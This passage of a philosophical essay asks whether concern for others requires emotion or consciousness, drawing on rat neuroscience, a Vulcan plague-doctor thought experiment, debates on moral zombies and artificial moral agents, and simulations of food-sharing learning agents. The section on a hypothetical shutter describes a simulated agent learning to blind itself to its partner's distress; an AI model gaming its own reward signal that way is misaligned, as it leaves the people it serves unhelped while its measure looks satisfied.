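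Luke Roelofs (2022), in *Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans*, takes a position between these two. Roelofs argues that "motivating consciousness" is what matters morally, meaning any conscious state that presents its subject with reasons for action. Pain qualifies because it presents itself as something to stop, while a bare experience of brightness does not. According to Smithies, Roelofs stays officially neutral about which states qualify, so a Vulcan's conscious thought that her neighbour needs help might be one of them. Roelofs is writing about moral status, but the idea can also be applied to concern, since we can ask whether the neighbour's trouble strikes her as a reason to do something without first asking whether she finds it unpleasant.

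A Vulcan might not understand her own judgement that something is important, though. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) doubts that a being without affect could have the concept of something's being wonderful. If "important" is like "wonderful", a Vulcan who had never felt anything would use the word as someone blind from birth uses "red", having learned from other people which things to apply it to. This raises a serious worry about where her values could come from, but less of one about whether she could act on them, since a blind person can know a lot about red, including that drivers have to stop at a red light.

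### Rats that want what they don't like

Chalmers also cites scientific evidence from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who has spent decades separating "wanting" from "liking". Berridge puts both words in quotation marks because he means particular brain processes. He measures "liking" by filming rats' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Newborn babies react in much the same way. He measures "wanting" by how hard the rats work for something or how quickly they approach it.

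In 1989 Berridge and colleagues used a toxin to remove most of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, from parts of rats' brains. The rats ignored food and would have starved without tube feeding. But they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths.

Cindy Wyvell and Berridge (2000) instead raised dopamine by injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain. Their rats had already learned to press a lever for sugar and that a certain cue meant sugar was coming. When the cue appeared, the rats pressed the lever much more with the drug than without it, but they didn't lick their lips more often when they tasted sugar.

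The oddest result comes from Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013). Whenever a particular lever slid into the cage, a rat got a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats soon learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran up to it and nibbled it, even though they hadn't yet tasted salt in their new condition and so had no memory of enjoying it.

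Marco Leyton and colleagues (2005) found similar evidence in people. They gave a small group of cocaine users a drink that reduces the brain's ability to make dopamine. The users reported less craving, but the cocaine made them feel just as euphoric and they took as much of it as before. So even the craving they reported was a poor guide to how much cocaine they would take.

The apathetic man who was delighted to see his brother but never thought of visiting him may be like the rats without dopamine in these experiments. The experiments are also strong evidence against the idea that animals pursue things only in proportion to how much they enjoy them.

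It is much less clear that these findings show motivation without *affect*. "Wanting" makes a cue attractive and hard to ignore, and an addict's craving can be one of the strongest feelings she has. The brain systems involved also play a part in fearful behavior. Alexis Faure and colleagues (2008) found that disrupting one end of a part of the nucleus accumbens made rats eat more, while disrupting the other end made them act as if threatened. Both effects needed dopamine. This looks more like a system for attraction and fear than one that drives behavior without feeling.

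Carruthers now thinks that desire has pleasure built into it. *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises part of his 2025 book, describes what happens when someone considers an option. She imagines the outcome, her brain's valuation networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and this response becomes part of how she represents the outcome. She then compares the options and forms an intention. Carruthers doesn't require the pleasure to be conscious, and he counts the brain's response to sugar arriving in the gut as unconscious pleasure. If he is right, a Vulcan would need some affect to want things in the ordinary way, but that affect could be entirely unconscious.

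Smithies draws a different conclusion from the same rats. He thinks a rat working for food it finds disgusting is like radioman, and so has motivation without desire.

The evidence also doesn't match what Chalmers wants it to support. His Vulcans pursue goals because they judge them important, but the experiments separate urges from pleasure and don't show that considered goals can be separated from affect. Berridge distinguishes these urges, which he calls "wanting", from the more thoughtful kind of wanting that the Vulcans have. The two often conflict, as when someone craves a drug that she believes is ruining her life.

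These rats had all grown up with pleasure, hunger and fear, and still had most of them during the experiment. The research shows that motivation doesn't need a matching amount of pleasure on each occasion, but it leaves open whether a creature could develop motivation, and stay motivated throughout its life, without ever having affect.

### A doctor in a plague town

Suppose that desire or will could supply concern without affect. A Vulcan doctor is staying in a small town when plague breaks out. The authorities are about to close the roads, and the last train leaves at six. She has spent eleven years on a survey of the southern stars, which she thinks is important and which nobody else is likely to finish. She stays in the town because otherwise four hundred people will have no doctor.

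She isn't being brave, since she isn't afraid, and she won't lie awake missing her friends. But unlike the cursed person, she is giving up something she values, a survey she will probably now never complete. A human astronomer would lose the survey and also be miserable about it. Concern requires us to accept being worse off for someone else's sake, and it is hard to see why the misery should be what counts.

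Her attention works differently from a human doctor's. A cough in the night doesn't alarm her, so she checks the beds every two hours, and she probably catches a rising fever sooner than an exhausted colleague would. She is more likely to miss the widow in the end house, who isn't ill but has stopped eating since her husband died. A neighbour with some experience of grief would know to visit. The doctor has to learn from what people tell her that a bereaved person may need company as much as food. Once she knows, she goes and sits with the widow. Her trouble is ignorance, which is hard to correct because nothing in her own life has been like what the widow is going through.

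Then a nine-year-old boy dies although she did everything right, so she has no mistake to correct and nobody to compensate. Like Phenumb, she believes that something valuable has been lost, and she goes on wishing the boy had lived. If she could bring him back, she would give up another eleven years of work to do it. Since she can't, her wish doesn't affect what she does. If a human doctor were this untroubled, we would wonder whether he had cared about the boy. Whether we should wonder the same about her depends on what caring is.

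### Caring as a matter of the will

Harry Frankfurt held that caring is a matter of the will. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) and later work, he distinguished caring about something from merely wanting it. Someone who wants an ice cream doesn't mind if the desire goes away, but someone who cares about her garden wants to go on wanting it to flourish, and would try to revive her interest if it faded. Caring also limits what a person can bring herself to do. Frankfurt's example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other. Luther had the strength to walk away but couldn't make himself want to.

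The doctor can meet all of these conditions. After three months she notices she has begun to spend her evenings on star charts, so she gives the charts to the schoolmaster to lock up. When a smuggler offers to row her out past the guards, she finds that she cannot bring herself to leave, and she doesn't want to become someone who could.

Helm objected, as discussed earlier, that the executive Martin can't start caring about his family by deciding to. Frankfurt would agree, since he thought that we have no direct control over what we love and that we find out what our will is like partly by running into its limits. So the example shows only that caring isn't a choice, which is less than Helm needs.

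A better objection is that Frankfurt makes caring too easy. Suppose radioman wanted to keep his urge to turn on radios, and took steps to strengthen it whenever it weakened. He would then have a second peculiar disposition, but it isn't obvious that radios would matter to him. Frankfurt accepts that caring can be this easy. He discusses a man who cares a great deal about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement, and says that the man really has made this important to himself, but is mistaken to do so because it isn't worth caring about. The doctor avoids this mistake because she judges what is worth caring about, and Frankfurt's theory of the will doesn't provide that judgement.

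### Caring as a matter of emotion

Agnieszka Jaworska objects that Frankfurt's account also makes caring too hard, since a three-year-old can care about his mother but is too young to have wishes about his own wishes. In *Caring and Internality* (2007), Jaworska argues that caring consists of emotions, dispositions to feel them, and desires, all concerned with the same person or thing. The boy is happy when his mother is happy, frightened when she is ill, and relieved when she gets better.

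This resembles Helm's pattern, and the doctor fails to fit it for the same reason. But Jaworska also explains why such a pattern belongs to the person herself, whereas a passing urge can feel like something that merely happens to her. She adapts Michael Bratman's idea that some attitudes are truly ours because they unify our lives over time. The boy's worry this morning connects with his delight last week and with how he will feel tonight, and these connections give his life some unity long before he can plan it.

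Bratman gave the role of holding a life together mainly to plans and policies, and the doctor has plenty of those. Each morning she continues what she began the day before, she keeps promises she made in March, and the boy's death still counts in her judgement of how the epidemic went. If the point of the emotions is to hold a life together, her plans and policies seem to do that instead. Jaworska's example shows that a person can care through emotion without reflecting, but it leaves open whether someone could care by reflecting, without emotion.

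### Caring as a matter of reward

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder offer a theory on which neither the will nor emotion is essential. In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), they argue that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, in a technical sense from the science of learning. When someone represents the thing as having happened, this produces a signal that changes her habits:

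learning signal = reward received − reward expected

Suppose the doctor's brain scores a recovery as 1 and a death as 0, and she expects three in ten patients at a certain stage to recover. The expected reward is then 0.3. If a patient recovers, the signal is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and she becomes a little more likely to repeat whatever she had just been doing, such as waking him every hour to drink. If he dies, the signal is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and she becomes a little less likely to repeat it. She needn't notice any of this. In people, dopamine carries much of the signal. Arpaly and Schroeder treat pleasure and motivation as usual effects of a desire, and caring about something as wanting it strongly for its own sake.

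On this theory, we can't yet tell whether the doctor cares, because that depends on how she learns. She cares if her patients' fates train her in this way, but not if she learns only by writing up each case and reasoning about it. It is surprising that caring would depend on this, since she might stay just as long and treat people just as well either way.

But the two doctors would respond differently to an argument against helping. In a reading of Huckleberry Finn that Smithies also cites, Arpaly thinks that Huck acts well when he helps Jim against his own principles, because he responds to the right reasons without recognising them as such. Now suppose that a doctor, like the man at his dying neighbour's bedside, is argued out of her reason to stay, because a clever visitor convinces her that the lives of strangers don't matter. If her desire to help comes entirely from her judgement, as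 Chalmers says a Vulcan's does, she could soon leave. A doctor whose patients have become rewards to her would still feel drawn to help the next one, or at least act as though she did, and she might decide that the argument must be wrong somewhere.

The Vulcan doctor could be argued out of her concern, which is a more serious gap than her lack of tears. Human pity doesn't depend on our theories, and it has stopped many people from acting on theories that would have harmed others. The doctor could adopt a policy of distrusting any argument for abandoning the sick, but this would protect her patients only until somebody argued her out of the policy. Pity and habit can also fail where judgement holds, for instance when a patient is rude, or smells, or is the hundredth that week.

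Suppose we change the doctor so that a cough interrupts whatever she is doing, she can't easily talk herself out of answering it, and each death alters how she treats the next patient. She will be more dependable, but on a functional theory of emotion it is no longer obvious that she lacks emotions, since these new states do much of what alarm and pity do. The doctor who acts on judgement alone is a clearer test of whether concern requires affect. She treats her patients' lives as important for their own sake, and gives up what she most values for them. If such a person is possible, we have no good reason to deny that she is concerned for her patients, though her concern would depend only on her judgement.

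One of her patients, a retired stationmaster, asks whether she will be sad when he is gone. She says no, and tells him about the star survey. He may prefer this answer to the one his nephew would give, since the nephew is very sad about him but has left.

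## Whether concern requires consciousness

The doctor in the plague town felt neither fear nor pity, but she was conscious. She heard the coughing at night, and there was something it was like for her to think that the widow needed company. Suppose someone equally diligent treats the same patients but has no experiences of any kind.

In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that a being without consciousness could not act for moral reasons. Her "moral zombies" are physically identical to humans but have no experience. They give to charity, protect the vulnerable and betray their friends just as we do, but they never enjoy having saved a life or suffer from having taken one. She grants that we can imagine them and that they could do a lot of good or harm, but so can a hurricane, which doesn't act for moral reasons. She thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in a limited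 way, since they help to decide who gets hired or jailed but have no experience.

Véliz requires sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. That would also exclude the plague doctor, who is conscious but feels neither.

### The woman's foot

Véliz considers a zombie that is standing on a woman's foot. The woman asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Véliz is more certain that a robot offering to carry someone's heavy shopping treats the person's struggle only as an instruction, because it does not know what aching arms feel like.

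Véliz argues that sentience gives people an "internal moral lab". Before we act, we imagine what the act would do to others, remember what pain is like, and perhaps flinch, which helps to stop us. She follows Hume in holding that beliefs alone don't move anyone, so an agent must be able to *feel* the pull of a reason. An agent that felt nothing could keep a weighted list of "values", but she denies that this would be valuing anything.

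She doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still want to relieve a woman's labour pain, because they have some idea of what pain is like.

Sentience isn't sufficient for moral agency either, since psychopathic people can feel pain but, in Véliz's view, fail to appreciate morality. She cites evidence that the more callous of them tolerate more pain, and suggests that moral emotions may require some minimum sensitivity to pleasure and pain. Jo Cameron, who hardly feels pain and is reportedly kind, is evidence against requiring a high minimum sensitivity to pain. But she feels plenty of pleasure and some sadness, so she isn't a counterexample to Véliz's main claim.

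### The blind person's red

Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that people need emotions to fully grasp what "wrong" means. As Jen Semler recounts in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), he compares the concept of wrongness to that of red. He imagines a blind person with a device that identifies the frequency of light coming from whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But colours can also make people feel calm, tired or happy, and Rodogno thinks she can't grasp these connections, because they depend on what the colours look like. Someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what it means for an act to be wrong.

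Semler thinks this sets the bar too high. The blind person can learn that blue calms people, and could guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Even if she misses something, it is implausible that she has no concept of red.

Rodogno says that we have to "master the normative attribution of certain emotions", which presumably includes knowing when guilt or anger is appropriate. But a person could perhaps learn when guilt is appropriate without ever feeling guilty. Rodogno also argues that people need emotions while they are growing up in order to acquire the concept. The patients with early brain damage give this some support in humans, but Semler replies that another kind of agent might learn the concept from examples or definitions.

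### Semler's robot

Semler asks us to imagine helping to build a robot that is a moral agent but isn't conscious, by which she means that it has no subjective experience. The robot could still have access consciousness, which means that information in one part of its mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning. She defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, and she argues that the robot could have all four capacities that moral agency requires.

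The first is action, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler points out that these often don't feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but she feels nothing in particular in believing it. A lecturer who wants a marker for the whiteboard may feel no longing for one.

The marker is a weaker example than the passport. On Smithies's theory, the lecturer wants the marker if she is *disposed* to feel pleasure at the thought of having it. She can have this disposition while feeling nothing, just as salt is soluble while it sits in the jar. The robot couldn't have this disposition, so Semler would need to reject this theory of desire or say that something other than desire moves the robot.

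The second capacity is having moral concepts and other concepts that bear on morality, such as pain. Semler agrees that nobody can fully grasp the concept of pain without feeling pain, but people use concepts they don't fully grasp all the time. The robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know what it owes them.

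The third is responsiveness to moral reasons, which has three parts. Suppose a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against going that way, and be able to change his route because of it. Semler argues that none of this depends on experience. People often feel the pull of a reason, as Véliz says, but they can also act on their reasoning when they feel no pull or feel pulled the other way. Semler mentions Ronald Arkin's claim that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't get frightened or frustrated. Arkin claims only that they might, and a soldier without fear or frustration might also lack pity.

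The fourth is moral understanding, which Semler explains with a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. A machine that only looked up verdicts in a rulebook would lack these abilities, but the robot would have them if it could reason well enough.

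It might still have no motive to do any of this. Semler first replies that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If some people help others for the others' sake, regardless of how helping makes them feel, moral motivation needn't come from feelings.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks we help *in order to* feel good, but it doesn't answer Véliz or Hume, who can say that feeling pushes us towards a goal without being the goal. Batson's high-empathy students seemed to want Elaine spared for her own sake, but they were still moved by a feeling.

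Semler's second reply, which is more useful, is that a non-conscious agent can desire that others do well and act on that desire. It won't care about people in the sense of imagining how they feel and being moved by that. But it might be less selfish than we are, since it would get no pleasure from having its own wishes fulfilled. It might also have no interest in anyone, and its makers would have to give it the desire or find a way for it to acquire one.

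Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. She says she has at least shifted the burden of proof to people who think consciousness is necessary. They would have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough to understand why hurting someone is wrong, and why having felt some pain would make the difference.

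### A disposition in place of sentiment

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reach a similar conclusion using John Rawls's political philosophy. For the purposes of justice, Rawls counted someone as a person if they had two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is valuable in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system without sentience could in principle have both, though they think no current system does.

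To have a sense of justice, a person must act *from* principles of justice and not merely in line with them. Rawls was worried about citizens who cooperate only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say the problem is that these citizens will stop cooperating when circumstances change, not that they lack the right feelings. On this view, an agent that would keep to the principles even when breaking them would benefit it is acting from them. Researchers could test an AI system for this by simulating a vote many times, with the system sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, although a clever system might realise it was being tested.

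However, concern must involve more than reliability. One proposed mechanism is an internal monitor that blocks forbidden actions. Imagine a man who longs to rob his neighbours but wears a device that paralyses his arm whenever he reaches for their door. He will never rob them, whatever the circumstances, but he has no concern for them.

Their discussion of the second power avoids this problem. Rawls says that attachments to others give rise to "devotions and affections", which an agent without feelings might seem unable to have. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that these sentiments matter here because they make others' flourishing part of what a person ultimately wants. In a system without feelings, a robust disposition to weigh others' flourishing in deliberation and action could do the same. The man with the device has no such disposition. A system that had it, and weighed other people's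 good for its own sake, would have most of what moral concern requires. It would also have to notice when someone was in trouble, even when nobody had asked it to check.

They add that even sentiments may not require sentience. The Stoics identified an emotion with assent to an evaluative proposition, so a system that really assented to "this man's death is a terrible loss" would be grieving. But the Stoic theory is hard to use in support of this view, because the Stoics thought that the judgements involved in grief and fear were mistaken and that a wise person would be free of them. Their theory also implies that the system has emotions, so it can't be an example of concern without emotion.

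Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also cite Nussbaum, who remarks in passing that bodiless gods could "care deeply about something in the world" because they would have the right thoughts and intentions. This is a reason to doubt that caring needs a racing heart, but not that it needs consciousness, because we naturally imagine that the gods are conscious of what they think. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that, for Nussbaum, people at least typically feel their emotions.

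Some critics will say that the system only imitates understanding, desire and the rest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar compare this to insisting that only wine from one region is champagne. They think real understanding and desire would add nothing to fair cooperation between citizens. That may well be right, but it follows partly from the purpose of Rawls's theory, which is to let people with different views of the mind live under shared principles. A state might be wise not to make citizenship depend on sentience even if concern does depend on it.

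### What the zombie leaves in place

Véliz and Semler both switch between discussing zombies and discussing machines, but a zombie differs from a typical machine in more than its material.

Suppose the passer-by at the pond has a zombie twin. When the child goes under, the twin's attention fixes on the water and it forgets about its bus. Its heart pounds, it wades in, and it keeps going when the cold reaches its chest. It sobs when the child coughs. For weeks afterwards it sleeps badly and avoids the pond. By definition, it has a functional version of every emotion the passer-by has. If the twin is concerned for the child, concern doesn't require feeling. But the case is no reason to think that concern is possible without *emotion*, since on a functional theory the twin has as much emotion as the passer-by.

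A rescue drone could save the same child by working down a list of priorities. Nothing in it resembles alarm or relief, so it has no emotional organisation for feeling to accompany. The possibilities are:

| | Conscious | Not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Organised by emotions | the passer-by | her zombie twin |
| Not organised by emotions | the plague doctor | the rescue drone |

Véliz's arguments work better against the drone than against the twin. The twin has everything in her "moral lab" except the experience. It once broke a toe, and now its stomach contracts when it pictures someone else's foot being crushed, and it steps back. When Véliz discusses the woman's foot, she says only that it is "unclear" whether the zombie responds to the woman's reason, though she later concludes that zombies can't be moral agents.

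Semler has the opposite problem. She uses the zombie to argue that a being without consciousness could use the concept of wrongness as we do. But elsewhere she describes an agent that has only cognitive empathy, and says that non-conscious moral agents would feel no anger at injustice. A zombie still raises its voice at injustice and winces when someone gets hurt. Even if it can live a moral life, that is little evidence that a robot could do so without even the functional versions of anger and empathy. The robot would have to rely on judgement, like the plague doctor, or on some other mechanism.

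The zombie example may not show that feeling is unnecessary either. Many philosophers think zombies are impossible, because anything that duplicated us completely would be conscious too. Those who accept that zombies are possible still disagree about whether the twin is concerned for the child. Kauppinen would say that it has no real emotions, while Semler sees no reason to deny that it is a moral agent. This disagreement could continue indefinitely unless someone can explain what experience contributes.

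### What having felt pain adds

Having felt pain might add motivation to protect others from it. People who have burned their hands are quick to pull a child away from a stove. But a zombie twin, which lacks consciousness, would be just as quick, because its burn would have had the same effects on its habits and attention. Some patients on morphine recognised their pain but didn't mind it, which also suggests that someone can feel the sensation without being moved by it. If so, the motivation comes from the way pain is connected to everything else a creature does, and an agent without those connections would need another source of motivation.

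Feeling pain teaches us what pain feels like, but Semler argues that we don't need this knowledge to understand why it is wrong to hurt someone. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand that it matters morally whether a person is one. A woman who has been sad doesn't know from this what depression is like, and a depressed friend might reasonably object if she claimed to. We know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine being one. Semler also cites Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters about someone else's pain is that they were hurt, and perhaps how much, not exactly how it felt.

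But all of these people have felt something. We know what it is for something to hurt, even though we can't imagine being an octopus, and without that knowledge we might not see why the octopus's suffering was bad. Semler raises this objection herself and calls what we share with the octopus a "kernel" of experience. Her examples can't refute the objection, because every human who understands suffering has the kernel.

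Part of the objection is common sense. If someone asks why pain is bad, the natural answer is that it feels awful. A robot could know that pain is bad, give this explanation, and apply it correctly to new cases, but it would have to take the explanation on trust because it would have no experience of its own to check it against.

It is less obvious that this would make the robot worse at treating people well. It would depend on others to tell it what hurts, which would be a real handicap with babies and animals, who can't. But our own experience of pain is an unreliable guide too. Well into the twentieth century, many surgeons, though they had felt pain themselves, operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed babies could hardly feel pain.

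Lastly, experience makes suffering vivid. Valjean knew that it was wrong to rob the boy, but his guilt kept him from explaining it away. Humans need that vividness because we get distracted and are good at making excuses. An agent wouldn't need it if it gave eight sick children eight times the weight of one without having to picture any of them.

So having felt pain gives us a little knowledge we can't get otherwise, and some vividness that makes up for our weaknesses. Neither seems essential to concern. Véliz adds that nothing can matter *to* a being that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider a similar objection, that a system's achievements can hardly be good for it if it feels nothing about them. They answer that a goal can also belong to an agent by fitting its other values, and that if an agent can state and revise its own goals, it would be paternalistic to tell it that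 those goals aren't really good for it.

The first answer is better than the second. We can respect what someone says about herself and still be unsure that it is true, and part of the dispute is whether there is anyone there to be paternalistic towards. The first answer also carries over to concern. If a system gives up its other goals to keep a patient alive, and revises its plans when they turn out to be bad for him, his life is important in everything the system does, in a way that the weather isn't. Someone who insists that his life still doesn't matter to the system is probably using "matter to" to mean "make a felt difference to". In that sense the claim is true by definition, and it leaves open whether the system is concerned for him.

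### Responsibility without guilt

Véliz worries mainly that if a machine harms someone and we treat it as responsible, we may stop looking for the people who designed and deployed it. She also argues that we couldn't punish the machine. Locking a robot in a cell would only be a show, because prison is a punishment only for someone who values freedom. Most theorists seem to agree. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes seriously the idea that robots could be both responsible and fit to be punished, but it quotes the military ethicist George Lucas as saying that most find the idea "utterly ludicrous".

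Some of what punishment does, however, doesn't depend on suffering. A zombie who had run someone over would hire a lawyer, beg the judge not to send it to prison, and drive more carefully afterwards. The threat of prison would deter it as well as it deters us. The threat would not affect the rescue drone unless the drone had goals that a prison sentence would interfere with. But neither would suffer, so punishing them could not satisfy people who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

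Semler describes a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no reason to deny that it is responsible just because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like. She admits that this won't convince people whose theories of responsibility center on emotions. P. F. Strawson, for example, tied responsibility to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If resenting a wrongdoer means demanding that he feel the wrong he has done, it makes no sense to resent the zombie. If it means demanding only that he admit the wrong, make amends and treat the victim better, the zombie can meet that demand, and so could the shopkeeper who kept a record of his wrongs instead of feeling guilty.

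Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), distinguishes whether an agent's actions can be morally wrong from whether the agent can be responsible for them. Something could therefore do wrong without being a fit target for blame. The thesis also holds that an agent without consciousness, even if fully responsible, couldn't play certain roles in the moral community. Comforting people may be one such role. Véliz observes that people in difficulty take special comfort from others who have been through something similar, and a zombie, lacking consciousness, hasn't been through anything in the sense they care about.

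Holding a machine responsible doesn't have to excuse its makers. When a surgeon is careless, the hospital that failed to supervise him can also be to blame. But Véliz is right to worry that a company whose robot hurt someone would have an incentive to shift the blame onto the robot.

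## What artificial agents show about built-in concern

Researchers can build an artificial agent with needs of its own, link those needs to another agent's, and then remove the link. This is something like an experiment nobody can run on the passer-by at the pond, in which we would remove her alarm and watch what happens to her concern for the child.

### Machines with something to lose

Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn, but Damasio, who described Elliot, has helped to propose a machine that might. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) point out that engineers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose goals. Living things have their own goals because they have to keep their temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the limits they need to survive, a process called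 homeostasis. Man and Damasio believe feelings reflect how well this is going and help regulate behaviour. They suggest using soft robotics to build machines that have to maintain their own bodies, and think such machines might come to have an equivalent of feeling. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes them as saying that "Today's robots lack feelings", because nobody designs robots to represent their own internal state in a way the robots could experience.

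Self-regulation alone is not much evidence of feeling. The survey *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that move more cautiously as their batteries run down, and calls this behaviour "anxiety-like". But a phone also dims its screen when its battery is low. Even a machine that did care about its battery could care only about itself, like the sea turtle, which looks after itself and ignores its hatchlings.

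Still, self-regulation gives an agent something to pursue, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how an agent could learn from it. Each regulated quantity has a set point, its ideal level. An animal's "drive" measures how far its body is from the set points, and its reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows:

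reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose energy is the only quantity, its set point is 10, and drive is the square of the shortfall, (10 − energy)². If an animal has 4 units of energy, a unit of food reduces its drive from 36 to 25, for a reward of 11. If it has 9 units, the same food reduces its drive from 1 to 0, for a reward of only 1. So food is worth more to a hungry animal.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided it gives less weight to later rewards. If it weighted all times equally, only the first and last states of its body would count, and a winter of near-starvation that ended with a good meal would bring as much total reward as a winter of regular dinners. Some of the impatience that tempted Frank's shopkeeper therefore helps the animal stay near its set points.

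An animal can also act before it is in need. In one simulation, an agent learned to warm itself when a cue signaled that an injection of alcohol would soon lower its temperature.

### Feeding a partner

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) examines what would make such an agent help another. It uses a simple simulation of an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Only one agent, which I will call the giver, can reach the food. At each step, it either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a one in ten chance of becoming low at each step. Low energy stays low until the agent eats, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

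Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of giver:

| Condition | Observes the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts towards its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Cognitive empathy | yes | no |
| Affective empathy | no | yes |
| Full empathy | yes | yes |

In the last two conditions, the giver's total drive was its own drive plus half of its partner's. Yoshida and Man call this "homeostatic coupling".

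Only the coupled givers learned to keep both agents fed. Uncoupled givers that could see their partner's hunger did no better than those that couldn't. Coupled givers that couldn't see their partner's hunger passed food very often as a precaution, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry.

The same pattern appeared in a corridor, where the giver had to carry food from one end to the other, and in an open field, where both agents could move. In the field, accidents sometimes left an agent unable to move until the other brought it food. A purely selfish agent might have gained from helping there, because the partner it saved could later save it, but uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help.

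The failure of cognitive empathy is not very surprising, given how the giver was rewarded. Yoshida and Man's analysis of the first task shows that eating is always best for the giver's own energy. The run ended if the partner starved, but a well-fed giver lost nothing by that because its reward came only from falls in drive. Its training therefore gave it no reason to pass the food. The result illustrates Hume's point that knowing about someone's need moves an agent only if it already wants something relevant, but it doesn't show that the want has to be an emotion.

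In the first experiments, the giver received information about its partner's state directly from the simulation. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, then made the giver infer that state. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The giver learned to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then read its partner's expression in the same way. This works only because both agents express hunger alike, so a giver would misread a partner that was built differently.

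In the corridor, the pair survived an average of 342 steps when the giver read its partner's energy but wasn't coupled to it, 2,147 when it was only coupled, and 2,812 when it was both. However, coupled givers did fairly well even when they hadn't been trained to read expressions and their readings were essentially random. Those pairs survived 1,628 steps with coupling only and 1,182 with both, though the results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected this and don't fully explain it. The result suggests that a giver can keep its partner alive without being good at telling when the partner needs help.

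### The price of one unit

A small calculation shows what coupling does. Suppose drive is again (10 − energy)², the giver has 9 units of energy and its partner has 4. The giver considers handing over one unit:

| | Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giver | 9 | 8 | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Partner | 4 | 5 | 36 | 25 | −11 |

If the giver weights its partner's drive by *w*, giving one unit changes its total drive by 3 − 11*w*. This lowers the total when *w* is greater than 3/11, or about 0.27. With Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5, the giver hands over the unit and its total drive falls by 2.5. It stops after one unit because a second would raise its own drive by 5 and lower its partner's by 9, which would reduce the total only if *w* were above 5/9, or about 0.56.

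Now suppose another engineer builds an agent without coupling. It prefers its partner to be well fed, and she gives that preference a weight of *w* relative to its preference for being well fed itself. If she measures both shortfalls in the same way, her agent gives the first unit when 11*w* is greater than 3. It hands over the same food at the same moments as the coupled agent, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching.

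Coupling an agent to its partner's hunger may be the same design as giving it a preference for its partner to be fed. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, the partner's hunger never lowers the giver's energy, although the word "coupling" suggests that it makes the giver hungry too. The partner's hunger only adds a term to the sum that determines the giver's reward, and we could just as well call that term a preference.

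If Churchland is right that parental care reused the circuits for self-care, coupling may have been easier to evolve than a separate preference for helping, but engineers can write that preference in directly. Coupling makes help depend on the size of the need, and the calculation shows that a preference can do this too.

### Closing the shutter

The two designs can behave differently if the giver can change what it sees as well as what its partner eats. Batson's experiments used an easy escape to separate personal distress from empathic concern, and the giver can have one too. Suppose it can close a shutter between the agents, which reduces its estimate of its partner's drive to zero.

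With a weight of 0.5, the hungry partner adds 18 to the giver's total. Passing one unit of food lowers the total by 2.5, while closing the shutter lowers it by 18 with no loss to the giver. A giver that learns from its *estimate* of its partner's drive, as the 2025 agents do, would learn to close the shutter, and so would resemble Batson's low-empathy students. But a giver that chose by predicting its partner's actual energy would have no reason to close it, because its partner would stay just as hungry.

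Yoshida and Man begin their paper by observing that people often feel "personal distress" when they see others suffer. That fairly describes what the 2025 design models. The 2024 design is harder to classify, because the simulation supplies the partner's true state and the giver cannot avoid it. None of the agents could block out a partner's state, so nobody has tested what they would do if they could.

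The giver that leaves the shutter open has part of what concern requires. Its partner's welfare is among its ultimate aims, and it gives up food for the partner's sake. But it treats welfare as a single number, so it wouldn't notice if the partner were cold or injured, or had eaten enough and wanted to be left alone.

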